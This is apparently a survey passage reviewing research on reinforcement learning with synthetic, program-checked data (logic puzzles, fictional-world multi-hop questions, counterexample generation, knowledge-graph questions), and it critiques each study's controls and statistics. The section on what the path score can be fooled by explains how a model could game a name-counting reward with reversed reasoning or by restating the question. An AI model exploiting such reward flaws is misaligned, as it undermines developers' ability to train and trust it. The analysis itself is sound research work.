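| Final answer | F1 score | Advantage with F1 | Advantage with 1 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, Finn | 1.00 | +1.27 | +1.73 |
| Cora | 0.67 | +0.35 | −0.58 |
| Ben, Cora | 0.50 | −0.12 | −0.58 |
| Ben, Eli | 0.00 | −1.50 | −0.58 |

GRPO also limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, if a token in the best answer had a probability of 0.5, raising it above 0.6 does not improve the training objective any further. The advantage applies to the reasoning as well as the final answer, so a lucky guess also strengthens the bad reasoning before it.

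With F1, the model can learn even when no answer in the group is complete, but the incomplete answer "Cora" also becomes more likely. Partial credit like this can be harmful, as an experiment with counterexamples shows below.

### The first claims of transfer

In early 2025, Xie and colleagues trained a language model this way in Logic-RL, using only knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. For example, Ana might say "Ben is a knave" and Ben might say "Ana and I are both knights". If Ben were telling the truth, Ana would be a knight, so her claim that he is a knave would also be true, which is a contradiction. Ben is therefore a knave, and Ana is a knight because her statement is true. A program can generate any number of these puzzles and check the answers.

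In *SynLogic*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to 35 tasks, including Sudoku and ciphers, and report that their mathematics results agree with Logic-RL's. For each task they wrote a generator with adjustable difficulty and a checker. A model learns nothing from a prompt on which every answer fails, so they capped the difficulty at the hardest level where DeepSeek R1 or o3-mini, strong reasoning models of the time, solved a problem at least once in ten attempts. They also dropped eight tasks that their smaller model never learned to solve.

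They trained the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on about 16,000 and 33,000 problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Base" is the model before this training, and "Instruct" is the version Qwen's developers trained to follow instructions.

| Model | KOR-Bench (logic) | BBH (logic) | BBEH (harder logic) | AIME 2024 (maths) | MATH-500 (maths) | AMC 2023 (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
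| 7B Base | 11.6 | 45.2 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 64.6 | 30.0 |
| 7B Instruct | 38.6 | 62.7 | 12.4 | 6.3 | 76.4 | 52.5 |
| 7B SynLogic | 48.1 | 66.5 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 71.8 | 55.0 |
| 32B Base | 10.9 | 58.4 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 68.6 | 45.0 |
| 32B Instruct | 54.7 | 84.5 | 17.5 | 10.0 | 82.2 | 57.5 |
| 32B SynLogic | 62.2 | 85.8 | 25.5 | 19.6 | 82.0 | 57.5 |

The gains in mathematics over the base models look large, but some of the gain is probably just learning to answer in the expected form, because base models have had no training in answering questions and Liu and colleagues tested them without worked examples. The instruction-trained models are a better comparison, and against them most of the advantage in mathematics disappears. The 32B model matched its Instruct version on MATH-500 and AMC and beat it only on AIME, a contest with 30 questions. More of the logic gain remains, although the 7B model did worse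 than Instruct on BBEH. Liu and colleagues also took some of their training tasks from BBH and BBEH. They checked that no training problem was identical to a test question, but new examples of a familiar task are still close to in-distribution.

*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games drawn as grids of text, with each game's own program awarding the score. The trained model scored 63.5% on puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a library of program-generated problems, which was better than the original model and versions trained on mathematics or code. However, these puzzles are more like games than like most real work.

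### From fictional people to real questions

*Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* describes a more demanding test of transfer, in which Kabra and colleagues trained models on invented worlds and tested them on questions about the real one. Each test prompt contained every article needed to answer the question, along with irrelevant ones, so the models did not have to rely on memory.

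They used four generators, with 10,000 training problems from each:

- PhantomWiki writes an encyclopaedia about 25 fictional people and asks questions of one to nine hops, such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching?"
- GSM-Infinity writes school arithmetic problems with 2 to 20 operations.
- Family Relationships describes a family tree and asks how two people in it are related.
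- Knights and Knaves has between two and six characters.

The four main models had between 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. Scores rose on all five sets of real multi-hop questions, including HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two Wikipedia articles. Training on PhantomWiki raised the scores of the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, by 56% to 131%. Even the arithmetic problems helped, though they don't involve looking up facts about people.

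Kabra and colleagues also tested the models on new fictional worlds with longer questions than any in training, and accuracy rose there too. On real questions with known intermediate answers, the models' reasoning contained these answers more often as training went on, although the reward depended only on the final answer. This suggests that the reward improved the reasoning itself, at least in the smaller models.

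#### The same problems with SFT

GSM-Infinity also produces a worked solution for each problem, so Kabra and colleagues could compare RL with SFT on the same data. The table gives accuracy on new GSM-Infinity problems and F1 on HotpotQA, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Test | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM-Infinity | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | HotpotQA | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
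| Qwen3-1.7B | GSM-Infinity | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HotpotQA | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

For the smaller model, SFT was better than RL on the training task but worse on the real questions, so a developer who looked only at in-distribution accuracy would have chosen SFT. The HotpotQA scores have standard errors of about 0.02, so the small model's gain of 0.04 from SFT could be chance, while its gain of 0.12 from RL almost certainly isn't. But the training budgets weren't equal, because RL sampled 16 answers to every problem and SFT saw one solution.

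#### Rewarding only the format

As a control, Kabra and colleagues then trained the same models with a reward for putting any answer, right or wrong, between the markers. The table gives F1 before and after training.

| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.36 → 0.38 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.13 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.59 → 0.64 | 0.64 → 0.67 | 0.34 → 0.35 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.48 → 0.47 | 0.66 → 0.48 | 0.27 → 0.26 |
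| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.02 → 0.43 | 0.14 → 0.30 | 0.04 → 0.20 |

Qwen2.5's score on HotpotQA rose from almost zero to 0.43 without any reward for correct answers. Much of that model's apparent improvement in reasoning came from learning where to put the answer. Kabra and colleagues conclude that formatting explains none of the gains in the other three models. That seems right for Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4, but less certain for Qwen3-1.7B, which gained 0.05 on HotpotQA from format alone and 0.07 from RL on arithmetic.

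Kabra and colleagues also trained models on real questions, with the same number of examples and the same reward, and this worked better than training on any of the fictional data. Each real dataset helped most on its own test. Fictional worlds are therefore most useful when a developer has few real questions with checked answers. The evidence for using them is also weaker for larger models. Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started with higher scores and improved less consistently, but limited memory meant sampling fewer answers per problem for these models, which may have hurt training.

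### Richer logic and deeper proofs

In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the content of the logic problems and kept the format fixed. Their generator, ScaleLogic, gives the model a list of facts and rules, along with four statements, only one of which follows from the list. It builds a separate proof for each statement, working backwards from the conclusion, then breaks three of the proofs by deleting a fact or rule. When the logic includes "not", it sometimes reverses part of a fact or rule instead. All four statements therefore look equally plausible, and the model has to search for a proof of each. Random five-letter strings replace ordinary adjectives, so knowledge of the world doesn't help.

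Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B at five levels, each adding a kind of rule to the previous one. They measured T, the number of training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy on new problems, for proofs of depth up to D. At every level the results closely fitted the formula T = a × D^γ, but the exponent γ grew as the logic became richer. To measure transfer, they averaged accuracy over eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two mainly in science. Before this training, the model averaged 49.4%.

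| Level | Example of the added rule | γ | Best average on the eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then | If Alice is a cat, she is a mammal | 1.05 | 52.0% |
| "And" | If Alice has fur and a backbone, she is a mammal | 1.67 | 52.0% |
| "Not" | If Alice is a mammal, she is not a bird | 1.77 | 53.9% |
| "Or" | If Alice is a pet, she is a cat or a dog | 2.11 | 56.2% |
| "Anyone" | Anyone who is a cat is a mammal | 2.60 | 60.1% |

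With simple if-then rules, doubling the depth of the proofs doubles the training needed. With the richest logic, the training needed grows roughly as the depth to the power 2.6, so doubling the depth takes about six times as much. With that logic, training took 98 steps for depth 8 and 414 for depth 14.

Longer prompts and more logical vocabulary don't fully explain why the harder levels are harder. Simple if-then problems of depth 96 took 80 steps to learn with prompts of about 3,000 tokens, while the richest problems of depth 8 took 98 steps with prompts a quarter as long. When Wang and colleagues padded if-then rules with empty phrases like "and True" and "or False", problems of depth 24 took 25 steps to learn, compared with 95 for genuine "and" rules at the same depth.

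Richer logic also helped transfer among models with about the same amount of training. After roughly 100 steps, the average gain was 2.3 points for if-then problems and 6.3 for problems in the richest logic. A developer with a small budget therefore seems better off with shallow problems in a rich logic than with long chains of if-then rules.

The largest gain, 10.7 points, deserves some caution because more than half of it comes from three mathematics contests with only about 100 questions in total. They count for this much because the average weights every benchmark equally. The other five benchmarks still improved by 3 to 11 points each, and an 8-billion-parameter model gained 9.6 points on average. Most of the ScaleLogic results come from a single training run per setting.

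#### Controls with an equal budget

ScaleLogic has better controls than the other studies. Wang and colleagues trained three comparison models on the richest problems of depth 8, using the same number of text sequences in each run. One used SFT on proofs that a logic solver had confirmed were correct. The other two used RL with a reward that ignored whether the answer was right.

| Training | New ScaleLogic problems | Average on the eight benchmarks |
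|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 49.4% |
| SFT on correct proofs | 97.3% | 24.1% |
| RL, reward for format only | 37.4% | 49.4% |
| RL, random reward | 32.2% | 48.1% |
| RL, reward for the right answer | 90.3% | 55.7% |

The format-only and random rewards produced no gain, so the improvement depends on the checker distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. SFT made the model almost perfect at the logic puzzles but halved its score elsewhere. Wang and colleagues attribute this to specialisation and forgetting. The style of the proofs may also have contributed. Correct answers averaged about 7 steps for the SFT model and about 50 for the RL model, so SFT may have taught the model to answer briefly on mathematics problems that needed longer reasoning.

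A logic solver also checked the RL model's reasoning, which was not part of its reward. Across 1,768 correct answers, the solver confirmed 94.6% of the steps. In 89.4% of these answers, the earlier steps were enough to prove the conclusion. Some of the others may have used valid arguments that the solver's strict test missed, so at most about one correct answer in ten lacked proper support.

#### How far depth generalises

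Models trained on deeper proofs could solve deeper problems, but for the two models trained at the greatest depths, 12 and 14, accuracy fell to chance at about three times the training depth. The decline began well before that, and at depth 28 the trained 4B model scored 40%, compared with 25% for guessing. Qwen3.5-397B, which has almost 100 times as many parameters, did about as well at that depth without training on these puzzles, although Wang and colleagues gave it only 30 problems per depth.

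This is real depth generalisation, and better than T5's near-total failure on long proofs built from logical axioms. But a developer who needs proofs of depth 30 can't assume that training on depth 10 will be enough.

### When skills do not combine

The gains shrink when the test requires an operation that the training never included. He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, using data structures, which are ways programs organise information. A typical problem gives an array, such as [1, 2, 3], and a list of insertions and deletions. The checker runs the same operations and compares the final array with the model's answer. Its rules are exact, but they describe procedures rather than logical deductions.

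He and colleagues trained some models on single operations and others on sequences, for the same number of steps, using problems of length 5 to 10, and then tested them on problems up to length 30. Models trained on single operations usually improved at those but made little progress on sequences, while training on sequences improved both. The gap was widest for a task that splits an array into parts, processes each part and merges the results. Models trained only on the separate skills soon fell to almost zero on this task as the arrays grew.

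He and colleagues proved a bound that helps explain this. Suppose one kind of step makes up 2% of the single-step training examples but 20% of the steps in ten-step problems. The model makes mistakes on 0.1% of the training examples, all of them on this kind of step, so it gets 5% of such steps wrong. A ten-step problem contains two of them on average, so the model can fail about 10% of the time despite being 99.9% accurate in training. In general,

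failure rate ≤ C × ε,

where ε is the error rate on single steps. C is the largest ratio, over all kinds of step, between how often a kind occurs in a whole problem and its share of the training examples. Here C is 2/0.02 = 100. Even if the training examples had exactly the right mix, C would be 10, the number of steps. The lesson for a developer is to include whole chains in the training problems, not only the links.

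To test unfamiliar skills, He and colleagues used two kinds of task. In the first, a model that had practised with values along a line had to organise points on a plane, which requires new operations. In the second, ordinary English hid a familiar data structure. For example, patients calling to book clinic appointments replaced numbers inserted into a tree. Gains were small on the first kind and modest on the second, and training directly on the harder plane tasks worked much better.

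This seems to conflict with the useful transfer to real questions that Kabra and colleagues and ScaleLogic found. One possible explanation is the amount of training. The data-structure models learned from about 19,000 sampled answers (30 steps, 128 prompts per step, 5 answers each), while the ScaleLogic model in the control experiment learned from about 200,000. The type of problem may also matter. Inserting and deleting numbers means following instructions in order, much like chaining if-then rules, and the if-then problems in ScaleLogic also transferred poorly. The richer logic problems require the model to search, abandon failed attempts and compare alternatives, as mathematics does. No experiment has yet separated these explanations by giving both kinds of problem the same amount of training.

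He and colleagues also ran a small test on a practical software task, in which a model turns a request into calls to outside tools. Training on requests that need one call did not prepare the model well for requests that need several. Training on requests that need several calls worked for both.

### Finding counterexamples

Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained a model to disprove false statements. They took theorems from undergraduate mathematics and dropped one condition from each. For example, dropping "greater than 2" from "every prime number greater than 2 is odd" leaves "every prime number is odd", which is false because 2 is prime and even. The model has to supply a counterexample, and a program checks it.

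A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the programs, so the data is not strictly rule-generated. One of the researchers reviewed 177 of the checkers' decisions by hand and agreed with 173.

Zouak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 1,000 examples with SFT, then continued with RL using one of two rewards. The dense reward gives partial credit: 0.25 for meeting the remaining conditions, 0.65 for breaking the conclusion and 0.10 for correct format, with a deduction of 0.30 for saying that no counterexample exists. The sparse reward gives 1 for breaking the conclusion and nothing for the rest. Applied to the statement about primes, their formulas give these scores:

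| Model's answer | Prime? | Breaks "is odd"? | Dense reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | yes | 1.00 | 1 |
| 4 | no | yes | 0.75 | 1 |
| 7 | yes | no | 0.35 | 0 |
| No counterexample exists | – | – | −0.20 | 0 |

The dense reward is 0.55 higher for a useless answer like 7 than for giving up, so the model learns to always propose something. The sparse reward treats both the same, but it gives full reward to 4, which isn't prime and so isn't a valid counterexample. After RL with either reward, about a tenth of the answers made the conclusion false but violated a condition.

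All the training statements were false, so Zouak and colleagues also tested the models on 347 true theorems. The table gives percentages. The first three rows come from one training run, and the last two are averages over four runs.

| Test | Before training | SFT | SFT, then RL (dense) | SFT, then RL (sparse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements disproved | 30 | 35 | 50 | 50 |
| True theorems recognised, training prompt | 27 | 0 | 34 | 65 |
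| True theorems recognised, direct question | 36 | 21 | 73 | 84 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83 | 82 | 88 | 88 |
| MATH-500 | 13 | 55 | 65 | 65 |

After SFT, the model could no longer recognise true theorems under the training prompt, and it scored zero in all four runs. Asked directly, it called 70% of the true theorems false. Sparse RL improved the score, and not only by making the model more inclined to give up, which would raise the score on any set of true theorems. After RL, the model declined to give a counterexample for 65% of the true theorems but for only 10% of the false statements.

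Whether RL left the model better than it started is harder to judge. On the direct question, the untrained model ran out of space before giving a verdict on 62% of the theorems and called only about 3% of them false, so part of the gain may come from the trained model finishing its answers. Part of the gain on MATH-500 may likewise come from following the required answer format, which Zouak and colleagues say the untrained model ignored, largely explaining its low score. The gain of five points on GSM8K is better evidence of transfer, because the untrained model already used the right format there. Since both RL models started from the SFT model, the experiment can't show what RL would have done without SFT.

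### Whether reinforcement learning teaches anything new

Two papers from 2025 take opposing sides in a dispute about these results. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu and colleagues argue that RL generalises better than SFT. Yue and colleagues suspected that RL mainly brings out what the base model had already learned, rather than taking its reasoning further. The two views are compatible, because RL could generalise better than SFT by strengthening habits the model already has instead of imposing new ones.

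RL did better than SFT in the controlled studies. It transferred better to real questions in Kabra et al.'s experiment and to mathematics in ScaleLogic, and in Zouak et al.'s model it restored an ability that SFT had removed. He et al. also found that SFT did well on problems of the same length as those in training but much worse on longer ones, where RL's performance dropped less.

But this doesn't show that SFT can only memorise. Morishita and colleagues used SFT on logical proofs, with a training algorithm that protects the model's earlier knowledge, and raised the average score across 31 benchmarks by about four points. Wang and colleagues don't mention any such protection in their SFT control. The wording of the solutions also matters. In all four comparisons, a program or another model wrote the SFT targets, whereas RL strengthens answers in the model's own words. Training with SFT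 on the model's own correct answers would separate the effect of the wording from that of the method. Until someone runs that comparison on these tasks, the safest conclusion is that SFT on templated solutions transfers badly unless the developer guards against forgetting.

The evidence on Yue and colleagues' suspicion is more mixed. Qwen2.5's jump from 0.02 to 0.43 on HotpotQA supports it, since the model could plainly already answer many of the questions and lacked only the format. The weaker gains in larger models also fit, because a model that already reasons well has less for RL to bring out. However, Kabra and colleagues argue that their fictional worlds leave no remembered facts to bring out, so the models must have learned to combine facts. The fictional worlds do rule out remembered facts, but a model may have learned to chain two facts from the millions of documents it read in pretraining,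 and RL may only make it do so more reliably.

A better test is to give the model several attempts. If RL only made existing solutions more frequent, it would raise the chance of solving a problem on one attempt but hardly change the set of problems the model can solve given enough tries. In ScaleLogic's results on six mathematics benchmarks, the most thoroughly trained model's average accuracy per attempt rose from 47% to 59%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 64% to 75%. On AIME 2024, it solved 20 of the 30 problems at least once, up from 12. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, accuracy per attempt rose from 43% to 48% but the share solved at least once fell from 76% to 72%, as Yue and colleagues would expect.

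So in mathematics, the training did extend the range of problems the model could solve in eight attempts, but the untrained model might solve many of the extra problems in several hundred. This matters less for a developer than for the theory, because a solution that appears once in several hundred attempts is of little use unless a program can pick it out.

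## Turning knowledge-graph facts into text, questions and rewards

The logic puzzles in the previous section state every fact the model needs. A knowledge graph can also supply facts that the model has to remember because the question doesn't repeat them. Suppose a developer trains a model on the triples (Ana, parent of, Ben) and (Ben, parent of, Cora). The model might then recall that Ana is Ben's parent, combine the two facts to name Ana's grandchild, or get better at questions about things the graph doesn't contain. It can do any one of these without the others, so each needs its own test.

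### Writing the graph out as sentences

The simplest use of a graph is to turn its triples into sentences and train on them as ordinary text. *Knowledge Graph Based Synthetic Corpus Generation for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training* (Agarwal, Ge and colleagues, 2020) did this for all of English Wikidata, which has about 45 million triples and 1,500 kinds of relation.

Templates for 1,500 relations would take a long time to write, so the researchers trained T5 to turn triples into sentences. For training pairs, they searched the opening section of each entity's Wikipedia page for sentences that also mention the other end of one of its triples. This gave 8 million sentences, but it also taught T5 to invent facts. Wikipedia usually gives a person's dates and occupation together, so T5 made up an occupation when the triples didn't include one. Given only the birth and death dates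 of the wrestler Neff Maiava, it called him an Albanian actor. A short second round of training, on a small dataset whose sentences match their triples exactly, reduced these errors. The researchers then used a BERT model to score how faithful each sentence was to its triples, and dropped the lowest-scoring 1%.

The program groups up to five triples with the same subject, so "Ana is Ben's parent" might become "Ana, a nurse, is Ben's parent." The resulting KELM corpus has about 18 million sentences. If Ben is Cora's parent, the corpus would never mention that Ana is Cora's grandparent, because that fact spans two triples with different subjects. Agarwal and colleagues say a later version could add missing facts such as grandchildren.

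They tested the corpus with REALM, a language model that looks up documents while it answers. The table gives its percentage accuracy with different document collections. Google-RE covers people's birthplaces, birth dates and places of death, and the other two sets contain questions people asked Google.

| Documents | Google-RE | Natural Questions | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 67.4 | 38.8 | 40.8 |
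| Wikipedia and raw triples | 76.3 | 40.3 | 42.9 |
| Wikipedia and KELM sentences | 80.3 | 41.5 | 43.9 |

Sentences helped more than raw triples, and the largest gain came on questions that a single triple can answer. But REALM could retrieve the sentences when it answered, so these results don't show that it had stored the facts in its parameters, which a model must do to run without the graph.

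Older evidence on that point is discouraging. Hou, Fu and Sachan (2022), in *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?*, studied ERNIE and K-Adapter, two BERT-era models trained on graph facts. They trained a small network to reproduce each entity's representation after the injection by mixing its earlier representation with those of its neighbours in the graph. They counted a triple as absorbed if the neighbour in it contributed more than 10% of the mixture. By this measure, the models absorbed fewer than 30% of the triples and almost none of those containing numbers or dates. A larger injected corpus did not mean better absorption. The 10% threshold is a judgement call, but leaving out the triples classed as unabsorbed did not affect the models' performance.

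Newer models can memorise invented facts, as the experiments on reversed facts showed, but learning new facts can make them hallucinate more, meaning they state false things as true. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that language models learn new facts in fine-tuning much more slowly than facts that agree with what they already know. As the models eventually learned the new facts, their tendency to hallucinate rose roughly linearly. This is a problem for anyone injecting a graph, because the triples most worth adding are the ones the model doesn't know.

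### Turning triples into multiple-choice questions

A triple can also become a question. Ma, Ilievski and colleagues (2020) write each triple as a sentence and remove the tail, which becomes the correct answer (*Knowledge-driven Data Construction for Zero-shot Evaluation in Commonsense Question Answering*). For example, (Ana, parent of, Ben) becomes "Ana is the parent of", with the answer "Ben".

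The wrong options, called distractors, are tails of other triples with the same relation, so they are the same kind of thing as the correct answer. "Cora" qualifies because the graph lists her as Ben's child. The program rejects a distractor if the graph lists it as another correct answer, or if its own triple starts with words that also appear in the question.

These checks can miss errors when the graph is incomplete. Suppose Eli is Ana's son, but the graph records only his father. The program could then offer "Eli" as a wrong answer to the question about Ana, and training would penalise the model for choosing it. Questions generated from real graphs have had this problem. One asks what a person can do, and all three options are things people can do, such as expressing boredom and checking the snow level. When five researchers answered samples of the questions, they agreed with the stored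 answer about 80% of the time.

Ma and colleagues made 535,000 training questions from ATOMIC, a graph of everyday events and their effects on people, and another 157,000 from ConceptNet, WordNet and Wikidata, which mostly describe objects and concepts. They trained RoBERTa to score the right option higher than each wrong option by a set margin. For comparison, they trained it to fill in hidden words in the same questions and right answers, written as plain sentences.

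The table gives accuracy on five commonsense benchmarks. RoBERTa was not trained on the benchmarks' own questions, except in the last row. CommonsenseQA's questions are based on ConceptNet, and SocialIQA's are based on ATOMIC.

| RoBERTa's extra training | CommonsenseQA | SocialIQA | aNLI | PhysicalIQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 47.3 | 65.5 | 67.6 | 57.5 |
| ATOMIC, sentences | 43.8 | 53.9 | 62.9 | 65.8 | 55.5 |
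| ATOMIC, questions | 64.2 | 63.1 | 70.8 | 72.1 | 59.6 |
| Other graphs, sentences | 57.3 | 49.3 | 65.3 | 67.2 | 59.4 |
| Other graphs, questions | 67.9 | 54.8 | 70.0 | 72.0 | 59.4 |
| The benchmark's own questions | 78.5 | 76.6 | 85.6 | 79.2 | 79.3 |

Training on questions worked much better than training on sentences in almost every case, and training on ATOMIC's sentences made RoBERTa worse on four of the five benchmarks. So it matters a great deal whether the training makes the model use a fact or only states it. But the questions also resemble the benchmarks, so part of the gain may come from practice at choosing between options.

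Training on the graphs that include ConceptNet, the source of CommonsenseQA, raised accuracy on that benchmark by 22.9 points. Training on ATOMIC, which is not its source, raised it by 19.2, so most of the gain can't depend on ConceptNet's particular facts. The source mattered more on SocialIQA, which is built from ATOMIC. Training on ATOMIC added 15.8 points there, compared with 7.5 from the other graphs. This gain isn't simple recall either, because Ma and colleagues kept the ATOMIC facts behind SocialIQA's test questions out of the training data. The question sets also transferred modestly to the three benchmarks that come from neither graph, adding between 2 and 5 points.

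They also tried harder distractors that resemble the question, but these lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 64.2% to 55.6%, perhaps because RoBERTa learned to pick the option that resembled the question least. Keeping only the questions that a model found difficult also lowered accuracy, because the difficulty often came from a distractor that was actually correct. Random distractors did about as well as any other approach.

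### Questions that follow a path

Single triples can't teach a model to combine facts, so Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025), in *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, generate questions from paths of linked triples in a medical knowledge graph. The graph comes from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which specialists have maintained for decades.

The program picks a starting entity, favouring those it has used least, and then follows random links without revisiting any entity. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, turns the path into a short case history and a question with one right and three wrong answers. One path runs from ethinylestradiol, a hormone in contraceptive pills that makes stroke more likely, to stroke and then to gliosis, a kind of scarring in the brain. The case history is about a woman who has taken the pill for ten years and has small spots on her brain scan,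 and the question is what process caused them. The text doesn't mention stroke, so the model answering the question has to supply that link.

A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is then given the path and writes out the reasoning. Two language models check the result, one of them the same Gemini 2.0 Flash that wrote the question, and the program keeps a question only if both approve. This filter is sensible, but no rule guarantees that the answer is correct, and questions can depart from the graph. In one example from Dedhia and colleagues, the path ends at nitric oxide, a treatment for high blood pressure in the lungs. Nitric oxide isn't among the options, and they present the model's answer, a different drug called sildenafil, as a success.

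They fine-tuned QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on questions of up to three hops. For testing they built ICD-Bench, which has 3,675 questions across 15 areas of medicine: 1,500 with two hops, 1,500 with three, 450 with four and 225 with five. No training question uses exactly the same path as a test question, but their paths may partly overlap.

To test whether longer paths help, they trained three versions with the same amount of computing. The first was trained on 8,000 one-hop questions 24 times each, the second on 16,000 questions of one or two hops 12 times each, and the third on 24,000 questions of one to three hops 8 times each. The third did best overall, but its questions were also the most varied, so its lead could come from longer paths, more variety or both. All three beat the other open models by 10 to 20 points.

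### Scoring the reasoning against the path

The path can also be used to check the reasoning. The checkers in the previous section scored only the final answer, so they did not penalise lucky guesses. Several groups have tried to get richer rewards from graphs. *RLKGF*, for example, derives rewards from a graph's structure instead of human preferences. The most detailed experiment is in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (Kansal and Jha, 2026).

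They generated 24,660 training questions of one to three hops with Dedhia and colleagues' pipeline and tested on ICD-Bench. Their reward has two parts:

reward = answer score + path score

answer score = 0.1 if the answer is right, −1 if it is wrong

path score = 1.2 × coverage + 0.3 if the reasoning mentions at least two of the path's entities

Coverage is the share of the words in the path's entity names that appear in the model's reasoning. The path score can't exceed 1.5, and a penalty shrinks it if the reasoning repeats itself.

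The main model was Qwen3-14B. One version was trained with SFT on all 24,660 questions and their written reasoning. The other was trained with SFT on 19,660 questions and then with RL, using this reward, on the remaining 5,000.

| ICD-Bench questions | SFT only | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| Hardest fifth of the difficulty scale | 48.9% | 56.8% |
| Options in a new order | 74.9% | 82.5% |

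RL raised accuracy by 7.5 points on four-hop questions and 11.1 points on five-hop questions, although neither model had trained on anything longer than three hops. The RL-trained model answered 89.3% of five-hop questions correctly, more than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest general models available when Kansal and Jha ran the test.

The order of the two stages mattered. In trials with the 8-billion-parameter version, SFT alone reached 70.9%, higher than any run that went straight to RL. Without SFT, adding the path score to the answer score also gave worse results than the answer score alone at all three training sizes tested. A model probably has to know roughly which entities matter before a reward for mentioning them is useful.

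### What the path score can be fooled by

The path score counts names. It ignores the relations between them, their direction and their order. Suppose the question is who Ana's grandchild is, and the path contains Ana, Ben and Cora. These are the rewards for four possible responses:

| Reasoning | Final answer | Path score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is Ben's parent and Ben is Cora's parent | Cora | 1.5 | 1.6 |
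| Ana's grandchild is Cora | Cora | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Cora is Ben's parent and Ben is Ana's parent | Finn | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| The youngest person is the likeliest | Cora | 0 | 0.1 |

The third response reverses every relation and gives the wrong answer, but it gets a higher reward than the lucky guess in the fourth. Kansal and Jha sampled only two answers per question. With two answers, GRPO's scaling gives the higher-scoring one an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however small the difference in reward, so training on this pair would push the model towards the wrong answer. A model could also gain reward by restating the question and going through the options, since these often contain names from the path. A correct argument, however, gets no reward for the word "stroke" if the graph's term is "cerebrovascular accident".

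These failures may be rare in practice, and when both sampled answers are right, the path score usefully favours the one that goes through the intermediate facts. The trials on the 8-billion-parameter model show how much the score contributed.

| RL reward after SFT | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No RL | 70.9% |
| Answer only: 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 79.5% |
| Answer only: 0.1 if right, −1 if wrong | 79.5% |
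| Path score only | 79.3% |
| Path score, with 1 if right and 0 if wrong | 68.0% |
| Path score, with 0.1 if right and −1 if wrong | 82.2% |
| All the signals they tried, including marks for style | 55.2% |

Checking the answer alone accounts for 8.7 of the 11.3 points gained, and the path score adds 2.7. With 3,675 questions, 2.7 points is about three standard errors, so the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain the gain, but variation between training runs might. The two ways of scoring the answer should have nearly the same effect when there are only two answers to compare. They did without the path score, but with it they differ by 14 points. Kansal and Jha attribute this gap to the heavier penalty for wrong answers, but the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer is nearly the same under both schemes (1.1 and 1.0). Unstable training seems at least as likely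 an explanation, and they report only one figure for each setting. The 2.7-point gain should be checked with several repeated runs before anyone relies on it.

A more careful reward would check the relations too. *Lung-R1* (2026), a system for diagnosing lung disease, bases half of its reward on the diagnosis, a quarter on whether the graph supports the medical claims in the reasoning, and a quarter on whether the relations run in the right direction. The backwards reasoning about Cora would receive a lower reward under this scheme. However, the scheme needs an extra step to extract claims from free text, and that step can make mistakes.

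### How much harder the longer questions are

In Kansal and Jha's experiments, RL clearly helped as much on long paths as on short ones, but the evidence that it helped more is weak. They conclude that their model learned to combine facts, because the benefit of RL grew with the length of the path. However, RL added 7.7 points over the whole test and 7.5 on four-hop questions. Only the five-hop gain is larger, at 25 questions out of 225. Its standard error is about 3.4 points, so it is only one standard error above the average gain.

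It is also doubtful that a five-hop question needs five steps of reasoning. If it did, accuracy should fall as paths get longer, but the model trained with SFT alone scored about 78% on five-hop questions and 76% overall. This may be because some paths include steps that the answer doesn't need. In one published example, a doctor is considering a muscle-building drug for a girl with bone cancer, and the right answer is that some of these drugs harm unborn children. The path also passes through brain tumours and a second cancer drug, hydroxycarbamide, but neither appears in the question or in the model's correct reasoning. A solver that measured the shortest proof, like the one used for Zhang and colleagues' puzzles, might well label this question as two hops.

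The same language model also wrote both the training and test questions from the same graph. Training can therefore teach that language model's habits, such as how it words right answers or what kinds of wrong answers it produces, and knowing these habits helps on questions of any path length. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did not have this training. The test with reordered options checks for one such habit, but it shuffled only the wrong options and left the right one in place. So the test questions differ from the training questions in path length and little else.

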